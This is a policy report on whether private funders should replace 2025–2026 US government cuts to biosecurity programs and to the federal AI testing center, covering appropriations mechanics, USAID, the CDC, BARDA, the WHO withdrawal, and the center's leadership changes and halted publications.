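# Whether philanthropy should backfill US government cuts to biosecurity and AI safety programs

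## What does it mean to backfill a government cut?

Backfilling a government cut means using private money to pay for work that a government has stopped funding. The practice matters most in fields such as foreign aid and public health, where agencies hold the budget but nonprofits, universities and contractors do much of the work. If the agency stops paying, a foundation can in principle pay the same people to carry on.

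In 2025 American funders faced that choice on a large scale. The Trump administration froze foreign aid, dismantled the US Agency for International Development (USAID) and dismissed staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main federal public health agency. These cuts affected biosecurity, the protection of people against dangerous pathogens. Two branches of biosecurity depend heavily on federal money. Global health security helps countries prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. Threat reduction consists of US programs that secure or destroy weapons materials and dangerous pathogens abroad.

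The administration also narrowed the remit of the small Commerce Department office that tests advanced AI systems. It began as the AI Safety Institute (AISI), became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. In this report, "the AI center" refers to the office under any of these names.

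### How federal money moves

A federal program depends on two kinds of law. An authorization creates the program or sets a ceiling on its funding, but provides no money. An appropriation provides the money for a stated purpose, usually for a single fiscal year, which runs from October 1 to September 30. *The Appropriations Process* (Saturno and Lynch, 2022) explains that Congress does not have to fund what it has authorized. Congress can therefore pass a new biosecurity law without providing any money for it.

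The budget process starts each year with the president's request, a proposal due in early February that has no force until Congress acts. Twelve subcommittees in each chamber hold hearings and draft the spending bills, the House and Senate agree on one text, and the president signs it. Congress rarely finishes by October 1, so it passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap that usually keeps programs at the previous year's funding rate and bars new ones.

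Once an agency has its appropriation, it obligates the money by signing grants or contracts that legally commit the government to pay later. The timing of obligation matters more than the timing of payment, because an agency cannot make new commitments with expired money. It has five years after the money expires to pay what it already owes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pocket Rescissions and the Impoundment Control Act* (2025).

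Small programs have little legal protection in this system. Saturno and Lynch describe appropriations acts as providing a lump sum for each account, with the details in committee reports that agencies tend to follow but are not bound by. A $5 million project will therefore seldom appear in the law itself, and an agency can often lawfully drop it while still spending every dollar Congress provided.

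### How the money stops

Congress can appropriate less for a program in the next bill. This is the most orderly kind of cut, because grantees can see it coming through months of hearings and drafts, and it normally lasts at least a year. A funder who wants the work to continue has to budget for years, and anyone who wants the public money restored has to persuade appropriators in time for the bill after that.

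A rescission cancels money that Congress has already provided. In July 2025 the president signed an act canceling $9 billion of the $9.4 billion he had proposed to cancel. According to the Congressional Research Service, no president since 1992 had used the 1974 budget law to get such a bill passed. A bill under that law needs only a simple majority in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to end debate. After a rescission, a grantee won't receive the canceled money unless Congress provides it again.

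Withholding, which lawyers call impoundment, is an administration's failure to spend money that Congress has appropriated. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, monitors compliance with the 1974 law on impoundment. GAO's *Impoundment Control Act* lists two forms that the law permits. An agency may defer spending for a limited set of reasons, such as achieving savings, but not past the end of the fiscal year. The president may also ask Congress to cancel the funding, which is called a rescission, and withhold the money for 45 days while Congress considers the request.

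The 45-day hold has an alleged loophole. If the president sends the proposal late enough in the fiscal year, the money expires during the hold and Congress never has to vote. Budget lawyers call this a pocket rescission. President Trump proposed one in August 2025 for nearly $5 billion in foreign assistance, and the Supreme Court let the cancellation go ahead without a final ruling on whether it was legal. In September 2026 he proposed another, for $810 million for health, education and other programs. According to Roll Call's *Trump’s funding cancellation violates budget law, GAO says* (2026), the White House argues that the 1974 law does not expressly forbid this. GAO rejects that reading in *Impoundment Control Act of 1974*, a letter to congressional leaders, arguing that the agency must be able to spend the money before it expires unless Congress rescinds it. Roll Call expected the letter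 to have little practical effect unless GAO went to court.

For a funder, when money is withheld matters more than the legal argument over withholding it. Money that officials hold back in March may reach the grantee in April, so the grantee may need help with only a few weeks of payroll. One-year money that an agency has not obligated by mid-August can be lost on October 1.

An agency can also cancel a single grant or contract while the appropriation behind it stays intact. Some cancellations are quickly reversed. *Behavioral Health System Shaken by Trump Funding Whiplash* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that the Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration terminated about $2 billion in grants in January 2026 and restored them a day later. Other cancellations last. Helen Keller Intl, a nonprofit that works on nutrition and tropical diseases, lost all its USAID programs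 in those fields, which had provided almost a third of its revenue, according to *Private donors raise more than $125M to fund aid programs* (Beaty, 2025). A grantee that receives a termination letter has little way of telling whether the cancellation will last.

Dismissals are harder for a private funder to repair. On October 10, 2025, more than 1,300 CDC employees received layoff notices. The next day about 700 of them received emails revoking the notices, and within a week a judge had halted the remaining layoffs (Michigan Public, 2025). A foundation that had rushed to hire those employees would have been recruiting people who still had government jobs. If a dismissal stands, a foundation can give the scientist a salary and a place to work, but not the federal post or its legal authority.

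When the government changes a program's remit, private money does not undo the change. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI center in 2025, he promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards" (MeriTalk, *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*). By November 2026, the center had stopped publishing its research and its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Some observers think that closeness to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more funding. A private gift equal to the center's $10 million annual budget would double its money, but would not change the reporting line or get the center publishing again.

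### Who is involved

Federal agencies hold the appropriated money and the legal authority, and they distribute much of the money through grants and contracts. Some also have an agency foundation, such as the CDC Foundation, which is a nonprofit that Congress set up to raise private money to support the agency.

Large foundations spend from an endowment or a founder's fortune, often on priorities their boards set years ahead. The Gates Foundation, one of the largest, planned to spend a record $9 billion in 2026 and will close in 2045 (Fortune, 2026). Bill Gates reportedly warned the administration that the foundation could not fill the gaps left by USAID, which distributed $43.8 billion in fiscal 2023 (Rogelberg, 2025, *Bill Gates reportedly warned Trump his foundation won't be able to fund*).

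Pooled funds collect gifts from many donors and let a small team choose the grants. After the 2025 freeze, the charities Founders Pledge and The Life You Can Save created one called the Rapid Response Fund. It worked with a group of former USAID employees to raise $4.5 million for threatened health and humanitarian programs, according to Founders Pledge's *New Philanthropic Model Unlocks $4.5 Million to Safeguard Global Health Programs* (2025).

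Some funders focus on reducing the risk of catastrophes such as an engineered pandemic or a loss of human control over advanced AI. The most prominent is Coefficient Giving, known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy. Biosecurity and AI safety are central to these funders' work, so they are more inclined to backfill cuts than a general health foundation would be.

### Six responses to one cut

A hypothetical outbreak-surveillance project runs on a federal grant of $5 million a year. Nurses at 40 clinics in two countries take blood from patients with unexplained fevers, a central laboratory tests it, and the results go to both health ministries and the CDC. The clinics and field staff cost $3 million, the laboratory and its eight scientists $1 million, the database and 30,000 frozen samples $400,000, and the American nonprofit that manages the project $600,000. In June, the funding agency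 ends the grant.

A funder could pay the full $5 million a year, which would keep the network intact but has no natural end. A foundation that pays out 5 percent of its endowment annually would need $100 million of endowment to support this one project. Bloomberg Philanthropies made this type of commitment when it promised to cover the funding gap left by the US departure from the Paris climate agreement (Evans 2025, *US foreign aid has collapsed. How should philanthropy respond?*).

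A bridge grant is a backfill with an end date, meant to keep a program alive until public money returns. Six months would cost $2.5 million. If the agency reinstates the grant by December, the funder has saved a working network for half a year's budget. Otherwise, the funder faces the same decision it faced in June, with $2.5 million less. The advocacy group Unlock Aid raised nearly $2 million for such a bridge during the government's 90-day review of foreign aid. By the end of the review, the group had concluded that the freeze was not a pause, and it shut the fund, as it wrote in *Closing the Foreign Aid Bridge Fund*. Project Resource Optimization (PRO), launched by former USAID employees, planned for a longer gap. It matched donors to about 80 halted projects and secured another 12 months of funding for each, the Center for Global Development (2025) reported.

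Rescuing only selected parts costs less. For $1.4 million a year, the funder could keep the laboratory, the database and the freezers but let the clinics go, on the theory that trained people, data and samples take the longest to replace. Real grantees have made similarly deep cuts. Beaty reported that Helen Keller Intl reduced a nutrition program in Nigeria from $7 million a year to $1.5 million before offering it to private donors. Research can offer even better value. In Rosenbaum's *How to Triage Billions in Aid Cuts*, PRO's co-lead gave the example of a $1.5 million study that needed only its last $200,000, without which the earlier spending would have bought nothing. In the fever network, however, the laboratory can't detect outbreaks without receiving blood, so the $1.4 million would preserve the ability to resume surveillance but pay for none in the meantime.

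The project could also move permanently outside government, perhaps to a university or a public health institute in one of the two countries. That might save most of the $600,000 in American overhead, but it would require new agreements over who owns the samples, and the CDC might give the results less attention. PRO's founders made a similar move. They had assessed the cost-effectiveness of aid while at USAID, and they continued that work for private donors, hosted by the Center for Global Development.

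A funder advocating for restoration tries to win back the public money by briefing appropriators, publicizing the damage or supporting lawsuits, rather than paying for the project itself. If a federal dollar is worth as much as a private one, a $200,000 campaign is worth its cost if it raises the chance of restoring one year's grant by more than four percentage points. Unlock Aid made a similar bet when it closed its fund, seeking $180,000 for a campaign to release billions that Congress had approved and the administration had not spent. But nobody knows in advance how much a campaign will raise the chance of restoration. The eight scientists also need salaries while the campaign runs, so a funder might pair advocacy with bridge funding.

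The remaining option is to do nothing, which is a respectable choice. The Novo Nordisk Foundation said it had no plans to prop up global health in the absence of US funding. If a funder does nothing, the $5 million stays available for other grants, some of which may do more good than the fever network did. The network then lapses, meaning that its activity ends and its staff, data or contacts disperse.

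### The dilemma

The case for paying is mostly about time. The ordinary budget round takes most of a year, and many USAID projects had almost no reserves. Rosenbaum explains that they spent first and claimed the money afterwards, so they were already out of pocket when the freeze came. Former USAID staff warned in Princeton SPIA's *After USAID Demolition, These Alumni Are Keeping Its Projects Alive* that as local organizations close, their know-how is lost too, which makes a restart harder even if the funding returns. Rosenbaum's team had expected grantees to last weeks or months, but some with other income held out longer, while others shut their offices.

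Backfilling is also expensive, and it may encourage governments to rely on donors. Dean Karlan, USAID's chief economist when the cuts began, told Beaty that some donors were reluctant, "rightly so", to clean up a mess that creates "a moral hazard problem". Moral hazard arises when people make a choice more often because they are shielded from its consequences. Here it would take the form of displacement, in which a government withdraws public money, or fails to restore it, because private money has arrived. Rosenbaum, who raised money for backfills, sees a similar problem in the old aid system, which he thinks had let local governments avoid providing services they owed their citizens.

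The effect of backfilling a cut depends largely on whether officials respond to visible harm. The mental health grants came back within about a day, and Representative Rosa DeLauro, a Democrat, credited national outrage, according to NPR's *24 hours of chaos as mental health grants are slashed then restored* (2026). As an opposition lawmaker, she had reason to say so, but if she was right, donors who had quietly covered those grants would have weakened the pressure that restored them. The end of USAID looks different, because Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that the agency had little to show for its work since the Cold War. An official who believes that will not restore a surveillance grant just because a laboratory has closed, so a funder who holds back to keep up the pressure may lose both the laboratory and the government funding.

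## What was cut from US biosecurity, and what came back?

Congress preserved most US biosecurity funding through 2025 and 2026, but it had less success getting the administration to spend the money, and many of the people who ran the programs did not return. A few losses had little to do with appropriations. The White House pandemic office lost its staff even though the law requires the office to exist, and the health department canceled vaccine contracts it had the money to continue.

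### The freeze and the end of USAID

By 2024 the US had formal global health security partnerships with more than 50 countries, up from 17 in 2014. Through these partnerships, it improved laboratories, trained epidemiologists and worked to stop animal diseases from spreading to people. According to *The Trump Administration’s Foreign Aid Review* (2025, last updated August 2026), a fact sheet from the health policy research group KFF, the US provided $1.25 billion for work with individual countries in fiscal 2024. It also gave $100 million to the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, and $250 million to the Pandemic Fund, which helps poorer countries prepare for outbreaks.

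On January 20, 2025, President Trump ordered a 90-day review of foreign aid. A stop-work order then froze payments and services, even for work already under way. Organizations running USAID's outbreak projects laid off staff. The freeze also interrupted funding for small essentials, such as transport for samples and phone plans for contact tracers, who find the people an infected person has met.

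On February 4, the State Department issued a limited waiver for "life-saving services". It allowed emergency work on current outbreaks to resume, including detection, containment and the supply of vaccines and treatments. The waiver focused on pathogens that could cause a pandemic or threaten US security, such as mpox and H5N1 bird flu. It seems not to have covered slower work, such as training epidemiologists. Even organizations that qualified had trouble getting permission to restart, and then getting paid.

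Meanwhile, USAID was losing the officials who worked with those organizations. Its staff for international outbreak response fell from about 50 to six within weeks. On March 28 the administration told Congress that it would dissolve the agency, and in July 2025 the surviving programs moved to the State Department's Bureau of Global Health Security and Diplomacy. That bureau had mostly handled coordination and diplomacy, while USAID and the CDC ran the work abroad, according to an earlier version of KFF's *The Trump Administration's Foreign Aid Review*. KFF also reported at the time that the Defense Department might let go up to 75 percent of the staff in its global health security programs. The administration also withdrew the government's 2024 global health security strategy.

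Congress went on funding the work while the administration took the agency apart. The continuing resolution of March 2025, which covered the rest of that fiscal year, provided $993 million for global health security at USAID and the CDC, the same as the year before. (The $1.25 billion for 2024 is larger apparently because it also counts other agencies, such as the Defense Department.)

The administration then asked Congress to rescind funding, including $900 million for global health, according to Devex's *Trump budget request and rescission plan slashes global health funding*. Congress agreed in July to cancel $500 million from the main global health account. KFF's *Breaking Down the U.S. Global Health Budget by Program Area* (2026) lists global health security among four areas that the cancellation could have affected. The programs therefore had at most $993 million for 2025.

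### What Congress provided for 2026 and 2027

For fiscal 2026, the administration requested $3.8 billion for the main global health account, $6.2 billion less than the year before, according to KFF's *Administration Releases Additional Details of Fiscal Year 2026 Budget Request* (2025). Congress provided $9.4 billion, in a law the president signed on February 3, 2026. The account still lost 6 percent, and global health security was among the areas cut (KFF, 2026). Across all agencies, global health security received $1.1 billion, about 12 percent less than in 2024.

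Congress also tried to make these amounts harder to ignore. For many global health programs, the 2026 act makes the amounts in its accompanying tables binding minimums for the State Department, though such figures are usually only guidance. ASTMH's *The Latest from Washington* explains that the same package contains a similar instruction for the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the CDC's parent department. It also requires HHS to notify the appropriations committees at least three days before announcing the end of a grant, which gives them a brief chance to object.

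Most of the State Department's money for global health security is available for two years, so officials can commit the 2026 money as late as September 30, 2027. A project that received nothing in 2026 may still get an award from that year's appropriation.

The administration's request for fiscal 2027, released on April 3, 2026, was $5.1 billion, somewhat more than its previous one. It would merge the separate disease accounts into one pool that the State Department could divide by country, according to KFF's *Global Health Funding in the FY 2027 President's Budget Request*. The House Appropriations Committee's bill provides $8.9 billion but names no amount for global health security, which received $615.6 million from the account in 2026, so Congress would have no minimum to insist on. KFF (2026) calculates that the House bill leaves $957.6 million unassigned, which could go to global health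 security, family planning or something else. If family planning received the bill's maximum of $461 million, at most about $497 million would remain for global health security, a fifth less than in 2026. More may be available, because the administration has in practice stopped funding family planning abroad.

The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released the last five of its fiscal year 2027 bills on November 16, more than six weeks after the fiscal year began. They included the bills for the State Department and HHS, which KFF's *Senate Committee on Appropriations Releases FY 2027 Department of State, Foreign Operations* (2026) summarizes. The committee was clearly worried about delayed grants. In its *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education*, it tells agencies to award money on time and to report monthly on any continuing grant more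 than 14 days late.

### What the administration spent

It is harder to establish how much of this money reached programs. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which controls the release of appropriated money to agencies, labeled global health funds "unallocated", which meant the State Department needed OMB's approval to spend them. Barry-Jester (2026), in *A Huge Grab of Power*, reported that legal scholars thought this probably broke the law. Congress had explicitly instructed officials to spend $524 million on family planning, $165 million on nutrition and $109 million on neglected tropical diseases, but they had made little or no effort to do so, despite the stronger wording in the 2026 act.

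On August 26, 2026, more than 100 members of Congress wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio and OMB director Russell Vought to demand the release of international affairs funding that would expire in five weeks (Office of Rep. Walkinshaw, 2026). They counted $7.5 billion, including more than $3 billion for global health. OMB was withholding about $1.35 billion of the global health money to pay for closing USAID. The State Department had told Congress how it planned to use nearly all of the other $1.9 billion, but had not yet committed the money to specific awards.

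Officials seem to have committed much of the money in September. Two days before the deadline, *Congress allocated $1.3 billion that the trump administration hasn't spent* (Tanis, 2026) reported a much smaller unspent sum. If the two counts are comparable, officials committed most of the $1.9 billion within about a month, and the remainder was close to the amount withheld for closing USAID. On October 2, *Global Health Watch* (Hull, 2026) reported that the fiscal year had ended with questions about the money still unresolved.

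None of these totals lists global health security separately, so they cannot show how much of its appropriation went unspent, but they do show how late the money can arrive. An organization could have waited until the twelfth month for an award, and by then it might have laid off the people it needed to do the work.

### Gavi, CEPI and the Pandemic Fund

The clearest restoration involved Gavi, an international partnership that helps poor countries buy and deliver childhood vaccines. The US had provided 13 percent of Gavi's funding since its launch in 2000. Congress approved a combined $600 million for fiscal 2025 and 2026, but the State Department withheld all of it.

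Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had reportedly objected to Gavi's use of vaccines containing thimerosal, a preservative used in multi-dose vials. He also said that Gavi did not take vaccine safety seriously. *State Department agrees to reinstate vaccine funding for Gavi*, from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease center, reports that World Health Organization (WHO) reviews have concluded that the small doses of thimerosal in these vaccines do no harm. It adds that Gavi had already begun to phase the vaccines out. In July 2026 the State Department agreed to provide the full $600 million, which would otherwise have expired on September 30. Senator Susan Collins, the Republican who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, credited pressure from the committee's members.

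The agreement covered only those two years. The administration's 2027 request includes no money for Gavi and makes any later contribution depend on reforms and vaccine safety benchmarks. The House bill allows funding for Gavi but does not specify an amount.

CEPI and the Pandemic Fund did worse. The administration canceled or suspended US contributions to both, although Congress called for 2026 funding at the 2024 level. In August 2026, KFF still listed the status of both contributions as something to watch. CEPI's was more urgent because Congress had made its 2026 money available for only one year, and it would expire if the State Department did not commit it by September 30.

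### The CDC's budget survived better than its workforce

The CDC's core public health funding has been roughly flat since fiscal 2023, with a slight decrease in 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The administration wanted a much larger cut, and its 2026 request would have eliminated the CDC's Global Health Center and most of the center's programs with individual countries. Congress instead kept the agency's global health funding at $693 million, according to KFF's *FY 2026 Labor, Health and Human Services, Education, and Related Agencies* (2026).

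The administration then changed its position. Its 2027 request keeps the Global Health Center and holds its programs at their 2026 funding, except for malaria and parasitic diseases, which would move to another part of the CDC. The request also gives the CDC a key role in replacing the WHO's functions. In July 2026, the center was still inviting applications for new work under the CDC title *Making America safer, stronger, and more prosperous*. A donor who responded to the 2026 request by funding a replacement for the center would have paid for something that Congress and, a year later, the president wanted to keep.

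The staff losses are more serious. On April 1, 2025, Kennedy ordered a 25 percent reduction in the CDC's workforce. The agency had already eliminated at least 430 positions in global epidemiology and surveillance in the first three months of the year, according to personnel data described in *Moving Backward on Biodefense?* (Feller, 2025). Most were in the division that works on outbreaks abroad. The October layoffs largely fell through, so most of the lasting damage seems to date from the spring.

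Flat funding does not bring those people back, and the House committee appears to have recognized this. It held the CDC's global health money at $693 million for 2027 but also told the agency to prioritize its existing international staff and report how many it has overseas, according to KFF's *House Appropriations Committee Releases FY 2027 Labor, Health and Human Services* (2026). The State Department was also planning changes to the CDC's role in PEPFAR, the US program against HIV abroad, and the lawmakers who wrote in August warned that a smaller role would weaken the CDC's ability to detect outbreaks in the countries where the program operates.

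State and local health departments lost money too. In March 2025 HHS moved to take back $11.4 billion in covid-era grants. Minnesota's health department stood to lose $226 million and the funding for 170 positions, Feller reports. The government had some justification, since Congress had provided the money as a one-time response to an emergency. But health departments had used it to build vaccine clinics and outbreak teams, and they had little time to find other funding.

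### The canceled vaccine contracts

The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), part of HHS, pays companies to develop vaccines, drugs and tests for emergencies. Companies have little reason to develop a vaccine against pandemic flu at their own expense, because almost nobody will buy it until a pandemic begins.

In May 2025 HHS canceled $766 million in contracts with Moderna for mRNA vaccines against flu viruses that might cause a pandemic, including H5N1. The government also gave up its right to buy doses in advance, according to KFF Health News' *In Axing mRNA Contract, Trump Delivers Another Blow to US Biosecurity*. In August Kennedy withdrew another $500 million from BARDA's work on mRNA vaccines for covid and other respiratory viruses.

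The main advantage of mRNA vaccines is that manufacturers can update them quickly when a virus mutates, because they carry genetic instructions for a piece of the virus. Rick Bright, a former BARDA director, said that growing a vaccine in eggs or cells can take ten months once scientists have a new variant's genetic sequence. Relying on eggs is especially risky for bird flu vaccines, because the virus could kill the chickens that lay them.

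An HHS spokesman said that further investment in Moderna's H5N1 vaccine was "not scientifically or ethically justifiable". He cited growing evidence of harm from mRNA vaccines for covid, but did not point to any published analysis. KFF Health News cited a trial of more than 30,000 people in which adverse effects of Moderna's covid vaccine were rare and temporary. It also cited a study that found about two cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, per 100,000 people who received Pfizer's vaccine. Covid itself causes between 10 and 105 cases per 100,000. These studies do not prove that an mRNA vaccine for bird flu would work well, but the record of the covid vaccines does not support HHS's objection.

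The cancellations shrank BARDA's overall budget little, if at all. The Senate committee's 2026 bill had held or raised it (Chmiola, 2025), and BARDA received about $1.8 billion for the year. HHS dropped mRNA vaccines but kept spending elsewhere, including $500 million on flu vaccines made from inactivated viruses, a much older method. Restoring the Moderna contracts would have required persuading HHS to change its position on mRNA, because more money from Congress would not have brought them back.

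The federal health agencies think that BARDA needs far more money. In July 2026 they published a professional estimate that they would need $53.3 billion for emergencies over the next three years, including $33.2 billion for BARDA. At its current rate, BARDA would receive only $5.3 billion, according to CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump*. Agencies have an incentive to overestimate their needs, but the estimate still contrasts with the president's request to cut HHS by 12.5 percent in 2027, reported in Fierce Biotech's *White House floats 12.5% budget cut for HHS in FY2027*.

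### The White House office and the World Health Organization

In 2022 Congress created the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy to coordinate the agencies that deal with outbreaks. It had more than 20 staff under President Biden. Six remained when the Trump administration took over, and all of them had left by the end of June 2025, according to *White House Empties Office for U.S. Pandemic Policy*, a Think Global Health article by Nikki Romanik, who had helped lead the office. Gerry Parker, a biosecurity expert who led a separate team at the National Security Council, resigned in July, leaving no senior White House official responsible for pandemic preparedness.

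Romanik naturally thinks the office was valuable. A less partial group, a bipartisan alliance of health security experts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, wanted to keep the function but saw some duplication. Its report, *A New Era in Health Security*, proposed merging the office with the National Security Council team. Instead, the administration let both lose all their staff. In September 2026, the Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* was still calling for the White House to rebuild its capacity. The loss of the office is the hardest of the cuts for Congress to reverse, because Congress has already passed the law requiring the office and cannot appoint its staff.

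The withdrawal from the WHO was also a presidential decision. President Trump announced it in January 2025 and stopped US funding at once. The withdrawal took effect a year later. The US left without paying its dues for 2024 and 2025, although US law made payment a condition of leaving, according to Foreign Policy for America's *Global Health*. The administration also declined to be bound by the WHO's revised rules on reporting and responding to outbreaks, or by the new pandemic agreement.

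Feller reports that American scientists and companies may no longer have reliable access to the flu virus samples that countries share through the WHO. The administration wants the CDC to take over the WHO's functions for the US, but the CDC can only get samples from countries that agree to send them. Neither the House bill for 2027 nor the president's request includes money for the WHO.

### The administration's case

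The administration's most general argument for the cuts is that the programs were wasteful. In its 2027 budget, the White House describes the old global health programs as full of "bloated Beltway Bandit contracts", meaning contracts with firms around Washington, and promises to do more with less. HHS expected its own restructuring to save $1.8 billion a year. Some critics accept part of this argument. The CSIS alliance, which wanted to preserve most of the programs, also asked Congress to require them to have clear timelines, measurable results and annual public reports.

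The way the administration made the cuts probably didn't save much in the short run. OMB withheld $1.35 billion that Congress had appropriated for health programs, and the administration proposed to spend it on closing USAID. The amount is more than a full year of US spending on global health security.

A second argument is that other countries should pay more. The administration wants other donors to give $2 for every $1 the US gives to the Global Fund, which fights AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. That is a reasonable demand of a fund that depends heavily on one country, but it is a poor argument against Gavi, which has received 87 percent of its funding from donors other than the US and would easily meet the same ratio.

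The administration is also replacing the old aid projects with multiyear agreements, which it negotiates with each country under the America First Global Health Strategy of September 2025. It wants most of these countries to pay for their own programs by the time the agreements end. According to KFF, every agreement signed by August 2026 covered global health security. Under the strategy, the US aims to detect dangerous outbreaks within seven days and mobilize a response within 72 hours of detection. The sums can be small. Tajikistan's agreement provides $38 million over five years, Health Policy Watch reported, or less than $8 million a year for HIV, tuberculosis and disease surveillance combined.

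Critics object mainly that outsiders cannot judge whether the agreements work. Cullinan (2026), in *Controversy, Secrecy And Suffering After Year One*, found secret terms, opaque purchasing and large unspent appropriations in the strategy's first year. Before the strategy appeared, the CSIS alliance had also argued that the State Department could not replicate the CDC's technical staff abroad, who often hear of an outbreak first because local health officials trust them.

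When news broke in May 2026 of an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the US government responded about as quickly as it had to the previous two outbreaks, and its initial funding was larger, according to KFF's analysis. The administration can cite this as evidence that the US can still respond to an outbreak. It is weaker evidence about surveillance, which is meant to find outbreaks before they make the news. A government can fund the response to a visible emergency quickly while neglecting the laboratories that would catch the next one early.

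The administration's reasons for the cuts suggest different chances of restoration. Officials who dislike contractors might fund the same laboratory through an agreement with the host country's government. The State Department eventually promised Gavi its money despite Kennedy's objection to thimerosal. The objection to mRNA vaccines seems firmer, and no comparable reversal has followed.

### Where the programs stood in late 2026

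| Program | Money before | Money now | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global health security work with individual countries | $1.25 billion (fiscal 2024) | $1.1 billion (fiscal 2026) | Mostly restored on paper; the State Department can commit most of its share until September 2027 |
| Gavi | $600 million for fiscal 2025 and 2026 together | The same $600 million | Withheld, then promised in July 2026; nothing in the 2027 request |
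| CEPI | $100 million (fiscal 2024) | Congress called for the same amount in fiscal 2026 | Contribution still in doubt in August; the 2026 money expired on September 30 unless committed |
| Pandemic Fund | $250 million (fiscal 2024) | Congress called for the same amount in fiscal 2026 | Contribution still in doubt in August |
| CDC global health programs | $693 million (fiscal 2025) | $693 million (fiscal 2026) | Budget intact, but the CDC eliminated at least 430 global positions in early 2025 |
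| BARDA contracts for mRNA pandemic flu vaccines | $766 million | None | Canceled in May 2025 |
| BARDA work on other mRNA vaccines | $500 million | None | Withdrawn in August 2025 |
| White House pandemic office | More than 20 staff | No staff from the end of June 2025 | Still required by law; experts were calling for renewed White House capacity in September 2026 |
| World Health Organization | US dues and other contributions | None | US withdrawal complete since January 2026, with two years of dues unpaid |

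## What changed at the federal AI safety institute?

Congress kept the AI center's budget at $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, and the administration then requested $27 million for 2027. But the center was damaged in 2026, when the White House removed a director after four days, the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments, and officials there began answering informally to the White House.

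### A new name and a new emphasis

The Biden administration created the center in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency for measurement and technical standards. The center has never had the power to compel anyone, so the government's testing depended from the start on companies' willingness to cooperate and on officials' attention. Leading AI companies volunteered to share details of their models with the center and to follow the administration's guidelines on testing, according to ABC News.

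Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the center in June 2025 and changed its emphasis. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, describes the new mandate as more focused on national security risks and foreign developments. For funders who worry about catastrophes, this was a smaller change than the removal of "safety" from the name suggests. The dangers they care about most, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, are also national security risks, so the center still covered them.

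In July 2025 the administration's AI Action Plan listed many tasks for the center, including bringing AI experts into government, developing tests and standards, monitoring AI progress in the US and abroad, and sharing what it learned with other agencies and industry. The center was also to check foreign models for backdoors, which are hidden means of access or control. But these tasks are only recommendations, and IFP points out that the plan uses "should" rather than "shall". Congress left the center's appropriation for the following year at $10 million.

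### Two directors and no publications

The center's problems worsened in April 2026, when the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, four days into the job. Burns had been a researcher at the AI company Anthropic. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, attributes the removal at least partly to the administration's antipathy toward Anthropic. In May the Commerce Department deleted a section of its website about the center's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft without explanation. In June the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments of models.

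Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned that summer after a few months. The head of NIST has also been the center's acting director since then. ABC News mentions other departures but doesn't say how many.

The halt to publication probably matters more than the turnover at the top. The center can't order a company to fix or delay a model, so its findings have an effect only if somebody else acts on them. When an assessment isn't published, those with a reason to act, including members of Congress, companies deciding whether to use the model, and foreign governments, learn of the findings only if the administration chooses to inform them. ABC News contrasts the center's work with car safety, where government researchers crash cars, publish the results and set national standards. Members of Congress began asking in August why the center's reports had stopped, but it had not resumed publishing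 by November.

The second renaming seems to have been mostly a change in terminology. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced a September 29 order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with the president's preferred "Super Intelligence", and the center's name changed to match.

The new reporting arrangement may matter more. Critics told ABC News that the center might alter or mute its findings in deference to the technology industry. Nobody has yet produced an example of a changed finding, but because the center publishes nothing, outsiders would probably not notice if an official softened one. The evidence for the arrangement itself comes from two former officials who spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the center.

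### Sidelined, or still at work?

Transformer concluded in July 2026 that the center had been sidelined, though it was not under threat. Its main evidence was that, earlier that year, the administration had imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and had delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. The Commerce Department, the center's parent, formally made the decision about Anthropic. The center seems to have tested one of the Anthropic models days before that model went offline.

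Yet the tests apparently had little influence on the decision. Transformer attributes it to a struggle among people close to the president, including his chief of staff, the Treasury secretary and several business leaders. This is strong evidence that the center had been sidelined, because the question was whether a particular model was too dangerous to release, which is the kind of question the center exists to inform.

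Transformer's other evidence is weaker. The safety documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with these models list several vulnerabilities that the UK's AI Security Institute found, but none that the American center found. But the companies write those documents, and the center may have reported problems that the companies or the government preferred to keep private. Transformer discloses that its primary funder is Coefficient Giving.

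There is good evidence that the center still does useful work. Two people familiar with its role told Transformer that it was continuing to test and study the most advanced models, as it had under President Biden. It also employs some of the strongest technical experts in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who formerly led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as their designers intend.

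The center also has support in both parties. In July 2026 the president's top science official, Michael Kratsios, told a House hearing that it "can certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The administration also expected to give the center a major role in the voluntary model standards it was developing.

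These accounts are compatible. The center can still find out what a model can do, but it has lost most of its ability to inform the public and seems to have little say in decisions. Events since July have mostly strengthened the case that it is sidelined. It has gone months without a permanent director, and the White House accord that six AI companies signed in September relies on the companies to police themselves.

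### What the center has to spend

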